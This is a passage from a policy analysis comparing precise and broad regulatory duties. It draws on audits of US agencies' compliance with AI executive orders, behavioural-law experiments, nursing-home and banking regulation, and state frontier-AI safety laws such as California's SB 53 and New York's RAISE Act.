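President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was far more ambitious. Researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) broke it into 150 requirements and tracked them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) says the order set much clearer tasks, responsibilities and timelines than earlier AI orders. After 90 days, the White House announced that agencies had completed all 21 requirements then due. The researchers could confirm that agencies had fully carried out 11 (52%). They rated eight more as in progress and found no conclusive evidence for the other two. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* reports that by day 180 they could confirm 49 (71%) of the 69 requirements that the White House described as complete.

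The White House relied on what agencies told it to judge whether they had carried out a directive, while the researchers wanted public evidence beyond the White House's fact sheet. Agencies had good reason to withhold some evidence. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, did not release its assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure because they could help an attacker. In other cases the government had published very little. The fact sheet reported that the Department of Transportation had set up a new working group on AI, but the researchers found no other trace of it.

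The researchers and the White House also disagreed about when a task is finished. The State Department ran a pilot programme for renewing visas inside the United States, which satisfied one clause. A related clause required enough visa appointments to remain available for AI experts, so the researchers marked that item as in progress. The verified figure of 52% is best read as a minimum for the share of tasks completed at 90 days, and the White House's figure of 100% as a maximum. The true share was probably nearer 100%, because most of the unconfirmed items showed some progress.

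GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) reached a more favourable result, finding that agencies had fully implemented all 13 requirements it examined, which were due by the end of March 2024. GAO could question officials, who gave it details that outsiders would struggle to find, such as the hiring of more than 150 people into AI-related jobs. But it had chosen only requirements with "clear expectations" for what agencies should have done by then, so its results can't show whether clear requirements are implemented more often than vague ones. The 13 requirements also applied to only six bodies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies have met all AI mandates for management and talent, watchdog says*. All six were central offices, such as the budget office, the personnel office and the White House science office. Many of the tasks were to issue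 guidance, set priorities or organise recruitment, which a central office can do without changing how a large department works.

Congress told the Office of Management and Budget to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI by October 2021, and the office missed that deadline by more than two years. Biden's order gave it a similar task, and it published the guidance on schedule in March 2024. GAO judged that this same document met most of the statute's requirements. Both instructions set a deadline, so having a deadline can't explain the difference. The second came from a president who was watching the results, after ChatGPT had made AI much more prominent than it was in 2021.

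### From 12% to 86%

The March 2024 guidance, Memorandum M-24-10, told agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a compliance plan. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of October 2024, 30 of 35 large agencies (86%) had published a plan or a statement that they did not use the AI covered by the memorandum. It compares this with the 12% that had published plans under the 2019 order.

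The two percentages cover different groups of agencies. The 41 in the older count included many small regulators, such as the Federal Maritime Commission. The 35 in the newer count were the 24 major agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990 and 11 others with at least 1,000 employees. A fairer comparison uses the 19 major agencies that appear in both counts. Five of them (26%) had published plans under the older order, and all 19 had under the newer one. The improvement is larger than it looks because the researchers counted older plans published up to 18 months after the deadline, but newer ones published less than a month after it.

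| | Plans under the 2019 order | Plans under the 2024 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to publish | Agencies that a committee was to designate | Agencies generally, under a definition in federal law |
| What to publish | Answers to a template | A plan, with a template, or a statement of no covered AI use |
| Where | A set web address | A set web address |
| Deadline | May 17, 2021 | September 24, 2024 |
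| President on that date | Successor of the one who signed the order | The one who signed the underlying order |
| Central list of who had published | None for these plans | AI.gov, though incomplete |

More specific wording can explain only part of the change, because the older duty already had a template, a web address and a date. The memorandum was clearer about who was covered and gave agencies without relevant AI something to file, both of which fixed faults that Lawrence and colleagues had identified. But the budget office did not say whether a sub-agency needed its own plan.

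Leadership differed more between the two orders. The plans required by the 2019 order were due four months after President Trump left office, and officials had little reason to expect his successor to ask for them. In 2024, the president who had issued the newer order was still in office, and his staff publicly reported on progress. But a change of president can't explain every delay under the 2019 order. The budget office's memorandum was due in August 2019, while Trump was still in office, but didn't appear until November 2020.

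Public tracking seems to have helped too. After Lawrence and colleagues released their first findings in December 2022, agencies including the Departments of Education and the Treasury published inventories or explanations. Congress held hearings and asked agencies for updates. Researchers from the same Stanford institutes wrote most of these audits and had recommended both clearer mandates and stronger leadership, so they are not neutral about why agencies improved. Their data also cannot separate the effects of clearer wording, White House attention and public tracking, which all arrived together.

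Lack of money is the easiest explanation to rule out, at least for the act of publishing. The Department of Commerce called AI governance "broadly unfunded", and agencies outside the Defense Department that sought money for their chief AI officers' offices requested $270,000 on average. The deadline led agencies to fill the chief AI officer post, but often with someone who had little time for it. Of the 80 chief AI officers whom agencies had publicly named, 71 already held another senior job, and some agencies told the researchers that they had combined the roles because of tight deadlines and small budgets.

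### Capacity as a cause

Lawrence and colleagues attributed the early failures mainly to a lack of capacity (too few staff, too little expertise and too little committed leadership) and said vague mandates made matters worse. They cited an analysis of 22,000 regulations by Bolton, Potter and Thrower, which found that vacant leadership posts and heavy workloads at the White House's regulatory review office held back presidents' priorities. For AI, Lawrence and colleagues inferred weak capacity from weak results, without measuring each agency's capacity and comparing it with its compliance. They acknowledged that agencies might also ignore orders issued late in a presidency or neglect work far from their main mission.

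The 2024 memorandum was worded the same for every agency, so the newer data allow a rough test of whether factors other than wording affect compliance. All 24 major agencies published plans, 19 of them on time. Of the 11 other large agencies, six published a plan or statement, three of them on time. The gap could reflect differences in capacity or in White House influence, since presidents have less control over independent agencies.

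Capacity probably matters more for what agencies do after they publish. Wang and colleagues examined the 42 full plans they found:

- 37 mentioned a body to govern the agency's use of AI
- 28 identified barriers to responsible use, commonly money, expertise and computing infrastructure
- 14 reported safeguards for generative AI (systems that produce text or images)
- 9 explained how they put those safeguards into practice

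Agencies didn't have to address every item in their plans, so the last two figures may understate what they did. Even so, naming a committee is much easier than building working safeguards. Based on interviews with chief AI officers, the researchers warned of "compliance theater", in which agencies formally follow the rules but neglect their purpose.

### After the rescission

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, 15 months after it was issued. Any requirements that agencies had not yet carried out lapsed unless another law or order also imposed them. In April 2025 the budget office replaced its two Biden-era memoranda with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. M-25-21 kept chief AI officers and compliance plans, and told agencies to publish an AI strategy by September 30, 2025. The inventories continued because a 2022 statute required them.

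The AI inventories of 11 agencies also grew, from 571 reported uses in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Much of the increase must reflect greater use of AI, since generative AI uses alone rose from 32 to 282, but better reporting may account for some of it.

Agencies' compliance plans under the new memorandum resemble the earlier ones. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* found that agencies cited many of the same barriers and differed widely in how they handled high-impact uses. The precise duty to publish a plan again produced plans, but the less precise duties those plans cover still led to very different practices.

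In its September 2025 catalogue, GAO counted 94 current AI requirements that apply across the government or affect all of it. The catalogue records due dates but doesn't judge compliance. Fifteen of the requirements fall on the budget office. The ten set by Congress or the president all have a date or a fixed interval, such as every two years. The other five come from the budget office's own memoranda, and four of those have no date, which gives the office flexibility it has an obvious reason to want. The undated duties include writing templates for the strategies and compliance plans, which agencies needed to meet their own deadlines.

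The catalogue also gives an update on GAO's 2023 audit, which made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, three agencies had implemented four recommendations. The other 16 had implemented none, although several had given GAO target dates in 2024 or early 2025. The agencies set these dates themselves, and nobody could enforce them because GAO's recommendations are not binding. Agencies have also failed to meet specific, dated duties in related fields. MeriTalk's *GAO Asks Congress to Revisit Federal Data Center Law* reports that none of 21 agencies had fully met its data centre requirements by August 2026, seven months after the main deadline.

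In 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found vague AI guidance and weak follow-up by agencies. In March it urged the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to improve how its AI guidance addresses privacy, according to *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026). The guidance did not specify which known privacy risks agencies should consider, and it gave direction on only two of ten challenges that experts had identified, according to the news site HSToday. In April GAO found that agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases despite White House guidance, according to *GAO Says Agencies Should Reflect On AI Procurements* (Lyskawa, 2026).

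The most recent audit, from October 2026, concerns the Pentagon. The department's plan for responsible AI set out 64 efforts for it to complete, and 29 were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The Pentagon had requested $435 million for its chief AI office for 2025, far more than any other agency, so a general lack of AI funding was not the obstacle. Little of the office's staffing went to responsible AI, and the department's 2026 AI strategy gave priority to speed.

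Vague duties also caused some problems. The department's council on responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. It had no charter setting out who was responsible for what or how often it should meet. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on generative AI guidance. Four parts of the department told GAO they had run into problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, GAO recommended a charter and action on staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both. A charter would settle how often the council meets, but officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during the office's restructuring.

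## Experiments and industry comparisons on precise and broad duties

The audits of federal agencies could not separate the effect of clearer wording from that of the other changes that came with it. An experiment can, because the researcher changes only the wording and randomly assigns who reads each version. Industry comparisons lack that control, but they involve real companies and inspectors.

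### Doubt about the law and doubt about enforcement

A person considering an act may be unsure whether it is illegal and whether anybody will punish it. Economists usually multiply these two probabilities into one. Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, tested whether people do the same. Several hundred students in Israel and the United States each read one version of the same hypothetical story and answered questions about complying. The expected penalty was identical in every version, but the source of the uncertainty differed.

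Feldman and Teichman found that people were less willing to comply when doubt about being fined came from an imprecise law than when it came from patchy enforcement of a clear one, even when the expected fine was the same. For example, if the fine is $1,000 and the act is plainly illegal, but inspectors catch only half of those who do it, the expected fine is $500. It is also $500 if inspectors catch everyone but there is an even chance that a court will find the act lawful.

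This fits poorly with Calfee and Craswell's model, in which F(x) is the chance of being held liable, whatever the reason. If real decision-makers discount a penalty more when the doubt is about the law's meaning, vague duties will produce less care than the model predicts, and mild vagueness will make companies too careful in fewer cases. The result also suggests that a clear duty can have some effect on behaviour even with little enforcement. The proposed explanation is that a clear law expresses a judgement about the act, and people respond to that judgement as well as to the fine.

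### Other people's conduct and self-interest

Vague wording doesn't always change behaviour by itself. Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, found that rules and broad duties had similar effects on compliance until participants learned how other people behaved. Learning that others broke the law had a much greater effect than learning that they obeyed it. A second study found a similar relationship between the clarity of the law and participants' self-interest.

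The likely mechanism is motivated reasoning, in which people interpret an unclear text in the way that suits them. Vague wording allows this, but people also need a motive, such as money or seeing others get away with it. An experiment that varies only the wording could therefore find no effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that wording never matters. AI developers have a lot of money at stake and watch each other closely. Feldman and Harel's result suggests that a developer will read a broad duty more loosely if it decides that a competitor is ignoring that duty.

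The best-documented numbers come from a study of a legal benefit rather than a duty. In *Behind the Veil of Legal Uncertainty* (2011), Feldman and Lifshitz asked 438 Israeli adults to imagine hiring an accountant for a firm they owned, either as an employee or as a contractor. An employee would be easier to supervise. One group heard nothing about the law. The others heard that a contractor could save them money, because the law gives contractors fewer benefits, but the certainty of the saving varied. The scores below measure how strongly people preferred an employee.

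| What participants heard about the saving | Expected saving a month, in shekels | Own preference for an employee | Expected preference of most others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None mentioned | 63 | 62 |
| 5,000 shekels, but a court might intervene | Unknown | 59 | 49 |
| 5,000 shekels, with an 80% chance that a court would intervene | 1,000 | 59 | 46 |
| 1,000 shekels for certain | 1,000 | 47 | 41 |

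A guaranteed saving lowered the preference for an employee by about 16 points, a little over half of a standard deviation (the typical spread of answers within a group). An 80% risk of losing a saving five times as large has the same expected value, but it shifted the preference by only 5 points, which Feldman and Lifshitz could not distinguish from no effect. The wording explained only about 4% of the variation in answers.

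People give less weight to legal consequences they can't be sure of, and Feldman and Lifshitz thought this was sometimes a reason to write vague law. If lawmakers want employers to choose contractors only for genuine business reasons, an uncertain saving will distort the choice less than a certain one. Tax authorities have the same problem with transactions that exist only to avoid tax. The result therefore supports precise duties and vague exemptions. For example, a developer that knows exactly where a threshold lies can train a model just below it.

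The last column gives reason for caution about all such surveys. Participants thought an uncertain saving would move most other people by 13 to 16 points, but reported a shift of about 5 points for themselves. They may be too cynical about others, or they may understate the effect on themselves, in which case the true effect of an uncertain benefit is larger than their own answers suggest.

Feldman and Lifshitz also concluded that the law's certainty did not affect people who cared most about the employee's interests, but this is doubtful. In that group, a saving that was certain lowered the preference for an employee by 14 points, compared with 16 among people who cared moderately. With only about 36 people in each cell, a real effect of that size could easily fail a strict statistical test.

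### Detailed instructions and good work

Critics of detailed rules expect people to do exactly what the text requires and no more. For example, an editor told to correct ten commas might correct them and ignore a wrong date in the next line. In *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017) designed an experiment that could distinguish compliance with instructions from good work. They asked participants to edit a document under eight combinations of three factors: whether the instructions were detailed or general, whether they mentioned good faith, and whether anyone would monitor the work.

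The researchers expected detail combined with monitoring to raise compliance but damage performance and trust, and detail combined with an appeal to good faith to help. In fact, detailed instructions improved performance compared with vague ones, probably because someone told only to "improve" a document must guess what the reader wants. This benefit depends on the person writing the instructions knowing what good editing looks like. Schuett and colleagues worry that nobody yet knows enough about some frontier AI safety practices to write such instructions, and the experiment can't address that concern.

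How precisely a norm is worded is also separate from whether it is binding. *Evaluating Norms* (Sheppard and Cushman, 2010) describes an experiment on charitable giving designed around this distinction. Its starting point was the American Bar Association's recommendation that lawyers do at least 50 hours of free legal work a year, which is precise but not binding. An experiment that compares "you must do 50 hours" with "try to help" changes both precision and force, so either could explain the result.

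Law can also work without defining careful conduct. *Laws and Norms* reports an experiment in which participants chose between actions that benefited them but could cost strangers money. Some participants faced no law. Others had to pay for any harm they caused (strict liability), or only for harm that outweighed the benefit (a negligence rule). Both rules made people behave more considerately, and strict liability seemed to have the greater effect. The experiment's negligence rule used an exact formula, unlike "reasonable care" in a real court, so vagueness did not cause its apparently weaker effect.

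A precise legal threshold can change people's opinions as well as their incentives. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2023) used legal thresholds to test whether laws influence what people consider acceptable. If disapproval jumps at the point where an act becomes illegal, although the act itself has barely changed, the law is probably responsible. Experiments with 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China showed that laws can shift social norms in this way. A broad duty has no threshold that could produce this effect. But a precise threshold can produce it only if the public knows roughly where the threshold is, and few people know California's 10^26 figure or its 15-day deadline.

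### From participants to firms

Most of these experiments measure what people say they would do, and the participants had no lawyers. A student reading an unclear law has a few minutes to decide what it means, while a large company can pay for a legal opinion, ask the regulator, or copy what its competitors have done without being penalized. The participants are more like Kaplow's landlord, who guesses because advice costs too much, than like a frontier developer.

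Legal advice could shrink the effect of vagueness if a cautious lawyer talks a company out of a convenient reading, or enlarge it if the company hires a lawyer to find and justify one. The experiments also test willingness much more than capacity, since no participant failed to comply because of understaffing like that in the Pentagon's responsible AI division, which had three people for ten posts. The experiments are good evidence that vague wording tends to weaken compliance when people have a reason to want a lax reading, but poor evidence of how much difference it makes to a company.

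Research on real managers also casts doubt on the usual explanation for why precision helps, that it makes punishment more likely. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, a study of nursing home regulation, found partial support for the idea that homes comply more when their managers think inspectors will detect a breach, but no support for an effect from the certainty or severity of sanctions. If that holds elsewhere, precise wording helps mainly when it makes problems easier for inspectors to find.

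### Thirty-one broad requirements and more than 500 rules

John and Valerie Braithwaite expected, as most people would, that inspectors would find problems more consistently with precise rules than with vague ones. In 1987, after a series of scandals, Australia replaced its nursing home regulations with 31 broad requirements negotiated by government, industry, unions and consumer groups. One was "The dignity of residents is respected by nursing home staff". By 1986, the United States had more than 500 federal rules for nursing homes, and inspectors in most states checked state rules at the same time, for a total of over a thousand.

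In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) write that they were rather embarrassed by Australia's nursing home requirements when they began an international comparison, and told American officials that the requirements still needed a lot of work. They then tested the requirements by having a single experienced nurse visit each of 50 homes at the same time as the official team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team could not discuss their findings until both had rated the home on every requirement as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required".

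The total scores that the nurse and the team gave each home had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody expected inspectors to judge consistently whether a home had a "homelike environment", but the nurse and the team gave identical ratings on this in 88% of homes, and in 94% after they compared notes. American studies had found much less agreement.

| Where | Homes | Time between the two inspections | Agreement |
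|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 50 | None | 0.93 on total score |
| Wisconsin | 20 | About 30 days | 8% of the breaches that either team cited |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | Second team cited 25% of the rules that the first team cited |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | 58% of the breaches cited |

The figures use different measures, which exaggerates the gap. Suppose two teams check the same home against 500 rules, and each cites 20 breaches, only five of which are the same. They agree on five of the 35 rules that at least one team cited, or 14%. They also agree that the home met the 465 rules neither team cited, so their verdicts match on 470 of the 500 rules, or 94%. American researchers reported the first kind of number, and the Australian percentages for single requirements are the second kind.

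The Australian result doesn't depend on easy passes, though. On 12 of the 31 requirements, fewer than half of homes passed, and the nurse was no more likely to agree with the team on "met" than on the two failing grades. The New York and Massachusetts study is the fairest American comparison because both teams visited the homes together, and its 58% is far higher than Wisconsin's 8%. The gap between the countries is probably real but much smaller than the extreme figures imply.

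Evidence from within the United States also suggests that the number of criteria matters. In an earlier Wisconsin project, teams of nursing home professionals rated quality using just 11 criteria and agreed fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.78. Their scores had almost no relationship to the number of breaches that government inspectors cited in the same homes under the detailed rules. The comparison is imperfect because the professionals were not government inspectors, but it removes the differences between the two countries.

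### How detail gave inspectors more discretion

*The Politics of Legalism* bases its explanation on observations of 59 inspections in Australia and 44 in the United States. No team could check several hundred rules in one visit. American inspectors looked for problems, agreed that something was wrong, and then searched the list for a rule to cite. Afterwards the team leader ticked "met" for every other rule without reading it. Some rules went unenforced because everyone in a state had forgotten them. Inspectors also tended to cite rules from their own profession, such as nursing or pharmacy.

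One team rated a home as meeting every dietary rule because its dietary problems looked too serious to investigate before the report was due. Two weeks later, the team sent a dietician, who found many breaches.

Long lists therefore gave inspectors more discretion, the opposite of what legislators intended. An inspector might find that one bad practice breached several rules or none, depending on how hard they searched. Inspectors told the researchers that how hard they searched depended partly on how much effort the home had been making. They could cite a repeat violation or choose a minor item with no real consequences.

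An Australian team had only 31 requirements to rate, so it could discuss each one. The team listed the positive and negative evidence and collected more if it had too little. It then had to explain its ratings to the home's management, which made it difficult to give a rating without thinking.

Detailed inspection procedures had similar effects. When inspectors counted how many residents took part in activities, managers wheeled in sleeping residents to raise the number. An American administrator told the researchers, "You can achieve paper compliance without real compliance." Inspections also became inconsistent whenever an unusually diligent inspector checked more than the paperwork. A New York study classed it as an error when one inspector examined how staff were treating a resident's pressure sore, since the procedure called only for reading the chart.

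Australian inspectors could also settle what a vague word meant by asking the residents. Two inspectors may never agree on what counts as nice food, but they can usually agree on whether a home's residents like the food they get. In Chicago, the researchers saw an inspector ignore a rule against a man and a woman in adjoining rooms sharing a toilet. Neither resident could use the toilet, and moving them would have upset both. The inspector warned the home that a colleague might cite it for the same thing.

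### What the Australian inspectors missed

Ratings can be consistent without being accurate. American inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more. They also watched nurses treat pressure sores and found that some were worse than the records showed. Australian inspectors did neither on their first visit, so they all missed these problems, which made their ratings more consistent. Braithwaite and Braithwaite admit this and recommend that Australia adopt the American practice of observing treatment.

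The Australian test also compared raters only within the same state, although it covered two states and the researchers suspected that ratings differed seriously between them. They warned that their whole claim might be wrong, since every study had a small sample and design flaws.

The Australian text may also have been less vague in practice than it looks. About 93% of the country's nursing directors had taken a course on the 31 requirements, and when 410 of them rated their own homes, they agreed with the inspectors 92% of the time on average. This is close to Diver's proposed test, in which people apply a rule and researchers check whether they reach the same answers. But the directors rated their homes soon after an inspection, so they may have been repeating what the inspectors had told them. The agreement fits Black's point that a principle can be precise in use when everyone involved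 shares an understanding of it. Such an understanding needs trust, which was scarce in the United States and which the researchers thought Australia had achieved only very briefly.

The comparison cannot show whether broad wording led to better care in Australian homes, because it measured inspectors' work and not residents' health. The American rules were also both more precise and far more numerous, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of precision and number. An inspector with 31 precise rules could still discuss each one. The evidence against having many rules is therefore stronger than the evidence against precise rules, and SB 53 has few enough duties that no inspector would forget one.

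*Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite and colleagues, 2007) extended the research and included data from England. The "ritualism" in its subtitle means going through the motions of regulation while losing sight of its purpose. The researchers saw this in America, but Britain's banks later showed that ritualism can also arise without precise rules.

### Treating Customers Fairly

Principle 6 of Britain's Financial Services Authority required a firm to "pay due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly". In the mid-2000s the regulator tried to make firms implement it across their whole business through a programme called Treating Customers Fairly. In 2006 it published six outcomes, such as customers receiving clear information and suitable advice, and left firms to decide how to achieve them instead of writing a detailed rulebook.

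But the regulator did set deadlines. Firms had to be implementing the programme in a substantial part of their business by the end of March 2007. By March 2008 they needed management information (data showing whether they were treating customers fairly). By the end of that year they had to be able to show themselves and the regulator that they were doing so consistently.

By the regulator's own account, roughly nine in ten of the larger firms met the first deadline, but fewer than half of small firms did. Small firms often prefer detailed rules, and a principle with no checklist is hard for a business of five people to apply. Most of the larger firms missed the second deadline. A firm could show that it was "implementing" fairness by producing a plan, but collecting data on whether customers understood a pension product required new systems. In late 2008, the regulator folded the programme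 into its ordinary supervision. EPA has similarly been prompt in naming toxic chemicals but late in evaluating them.

The dates made it possible to count failures, which a principle alone would not have done, but they didn't make firms treat customers fairly. Throughout these years, British banks sold payment protection insurance, meant to cover loan repayments if a borrower fell ill or lost a job, to many people who could never have claimed on it. Banks eventually paid about £38 billion in compensation.

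Detailed sales rules and the broad duty in Principle 6 both applied to payment protection insurance, but neither prevented its mis-selling. When the regulator told banks to compensate customers, the banks went to court, arguing that a firm could not owe compensation under a principle if it had followed the specific rules. The High Court rejected this argument in 2011. The broad duty therefore allowed the regulator to deal with the harm afterwards, including where banks might have complied with the detailed rules.

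The Financial Conduct Authority, which replaced the old regulator in 2013, has moved towards more detail without abandoning broad duties. Its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Supporting rules cover price and value, product design, customers' understanding and customer support, and the guidance runs to over a hundred pages. Firms' boards must review the results every year. Black predicted in 2008 that guidance would accumulate around a principle in this way.

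After the financial crisis, British supervisors also questioned firms' decisions more often instead of relying on what managers told them, so it's hard to say how much the more detailed wording has achieved.

### When firms write their own rules

Management-based regulation, the approach that SB 53 takes to frontier AI frameworks, leaves the contents of a safety plan to the company. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explained that whether this approach makes sense depends on whether the regulated companies are alike and whether the government can measure the results it wants.

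If companies are alike, a regulator can find a good technology and require everyone to use it. If it can measure results cheaply, it can set a limit and let each company decide how to meet it, as with chimney emissions. Management-based regulation suits the remaining cases, where companies differ and results are hard to observe. Food factories, for example, each have their own machinery, and an inspector can't test every sausage for bacteria. The companies know more about their processes than the government does, so the law requires them to use that knowledge.

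When companies write their own plans, a company that knows more than the government can produce one that looks thorough but changes little. Officials therefore have to decide how closely to specify the planning, whether to approve the plans, and whether to check that companies follow them. Each of these tasks requires some of the expertise the government hoped not to need.

Laws on toxic chemicals are one of the few cases with measured results. From the late 1980s, 14 US states required factories to plan how to reduce toxic pollution or their use of toxic chemicals. Massachusetts, for example, required large users to work out where each chemical went and what it cost them, and to consider alternatives. A certified planner had to approve the plan, but the company did not have to carry it out.

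In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear compared factories in these states with factories elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect. Factories subject to the laws cut their toxic releases by about 30% more than they otherwise would have, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. The extra reduction faded after about six years.

A 30% effect from a duty to write a plan is surprisingly large. The explanation that best fits the timing is that planning revealed savings managers had overlooked, such as a solvent the factory was paying both to buy and to dispose of. Once a factory had found these savings, later plans had less to add. The effect would not necessarily carry over to risks whose reduction costs a company money and saves it nothing, and a safeguard that slows the release of an AI model is closer to that case.

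Measurement is a problem here too, because factories report their own releases, and only for chemicals they use above a set threshold. In a separate study of Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the apparent decline in reported releases could have come from factories dropping below the threshold and ceasing to report. A factory whose use fell from just above the threshold to just below it would appear to have eliminated a chemical it was still using. The precise rule about who had to report may therefore have distorted the main evidence on the broad duty to plan.

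Whether companies follow their plans seems to depend on who monitors them. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) studied firms in China certified to management standards from the International Organization for Standardization. How fully the firms chose to comply depended on their own capabilities and on their customers' preferences, monitoring and expected sanctions. The certificates were voluntary, not legal duties, and customers cared about them. But all the firms could show the same certificate however fully they complied, just as all of OpenAI's competitors can publish a framework whether or not they follow it.

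### What the inspectors did

In the editing experiment, people who wanted to know what good work looked like did better work when they had detailed instructions. Administrators of American nursing homes used the details of the inspection procedure to learn what inspectors would check. The same rule can serve both purposes, and which one matters more depends on whether its readers lack knowledge or willingness. Feldman and Harel's participants lacked neither until they had a selfish motive or saw a bad example.

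Inspectors also worked differently. American nursing home inspectors spent much of their time on forms, while Australian inspectors argued about each requirement and had to defend their ratings to the home. British supervisors assessed banks' progress with Treating Customers Fairly while those banks were selling bad insurance, so a broad duty and a conversation with the regulator are not enough if the conversation is mostly about the firm's own account of itself. Australian inspectors could talk to residents, who had no reason to flatter the home.

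A frontier AI developer has no close equivalent of those residents, because the people who might suffer from a catastrophic failure are outside the company and can't tell an inspector how safely it stores its models. Staff can, so whistleblower protections matter more for enforcing a broad duty than for enforcing a filing deadline. Inspectors could also copy the American practice that the Braithwaites admired and watch the work being done instead of reading the record of it.

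## How AI safety laws combine numerical thresholds with broad duties

Most AI safety laws combine precise and broad duties. They tend to specify exactly which companies must act and by when, but let the companies choose the safety measures.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations or starts a training run meant to pass that figure. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has most of the duties. A startup that trains such a model with billions of dollars in investment but little revenue is only a frontier developer. It must publish a short report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The penalty clause in the text that AGORA reproduces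 names only large developers, so the startup would not face the $1 million penalty even if it failed to report an incident.

The framework is the law's main safety requirement, but the law leaves its content almost entirely to the developer. A large developer must describe how it "approaches" ten topics, including the capability levels it treats as dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The act does not specify how much danger is too much or how strong safeguards must be. A company that wrote "we use outside testers when we judge it useful" would have described an approach to outside testing. A developer can also loosen its framework later by any amount, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change.

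The transparency report is due on or before a model's release. Every frontier developer must include seven specified items, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The act does not say how detailed these summaries must be.

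Some deadlines are flexible too. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that they choose. Incident reports have firmer deadlines of 15 days or 24 hours. The 24-hour report, unlike the 15-day one, goes to whichever authority fits the danger, such as the police.

Penalties depend on the severity of the violation. An analysis for the California Legislature lists further late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, and kept assessments of internal use from the public. Another amendment exempted false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a court would have to judge reasonableness to enforce this prohibition, one of the plainest in the act.

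The Legislature also found that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". That phrase appears only in the act's findings, and no section requires anyone to take due care.

### New York, Illinois and California's autumn bills

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, which copied California's 10^26 and $500 million thresholds (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*).

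Earlier versions of the act relied more on broad language. The version described in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* required "reasonable protections" against critical harm and covered models that a developer trained on the output of a larger one. It also required developers to state their own requirements specifically enough that others could readily determine whether they had followed them. That clause would have addressed the weakness of frameworks that companies write for themselves. The final act uses a list of topics much like California's.

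New York sets stricter deadlines than California and gives officials a larger role. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in imminent danger. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, and its guidance already sets quarterly deadlines for internal-use summaries, which California lets companies schedule themselves, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Large developers must register by January 1, 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

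Illinois signed a similar law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It adds yearly independent audits of whether large developers follow their own frameworks, though the audits and most other duties start only in 2028 (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*). TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The objection is fair, but a developer could remove much of the subjectivity by writing a framework that an auditor can check.

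California's two September audit laws are SB 813, which covers audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405, which sets standards for auditors' independence. Two other bills from the same month apply to uses of AI rather than to frontier models. SB 1119 requires child safety audits of companion chatbots. SB 947 stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and business groups complained of its "undefined standards", according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Kuang reported that Newsom's September order for new safety rules revived parts of SB 1047.

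### Reasonable care in SB 1047 and Colorado

SB 1047 set thresholds for new models and lower ones for modified models. It would have required developers to undergo a yearly audit, report incidents within 72 hours, and be able to shut a model down completely. Operators of computing clusters would have had to identify their customers.

The bill's broad requirement was a duty of care. In August 2024 legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a phrase courts have interpreted for well over a century. The bill allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that just met the $100 million threshold, the first penalty could have reached $10 million, ten times the cap in SB 53.

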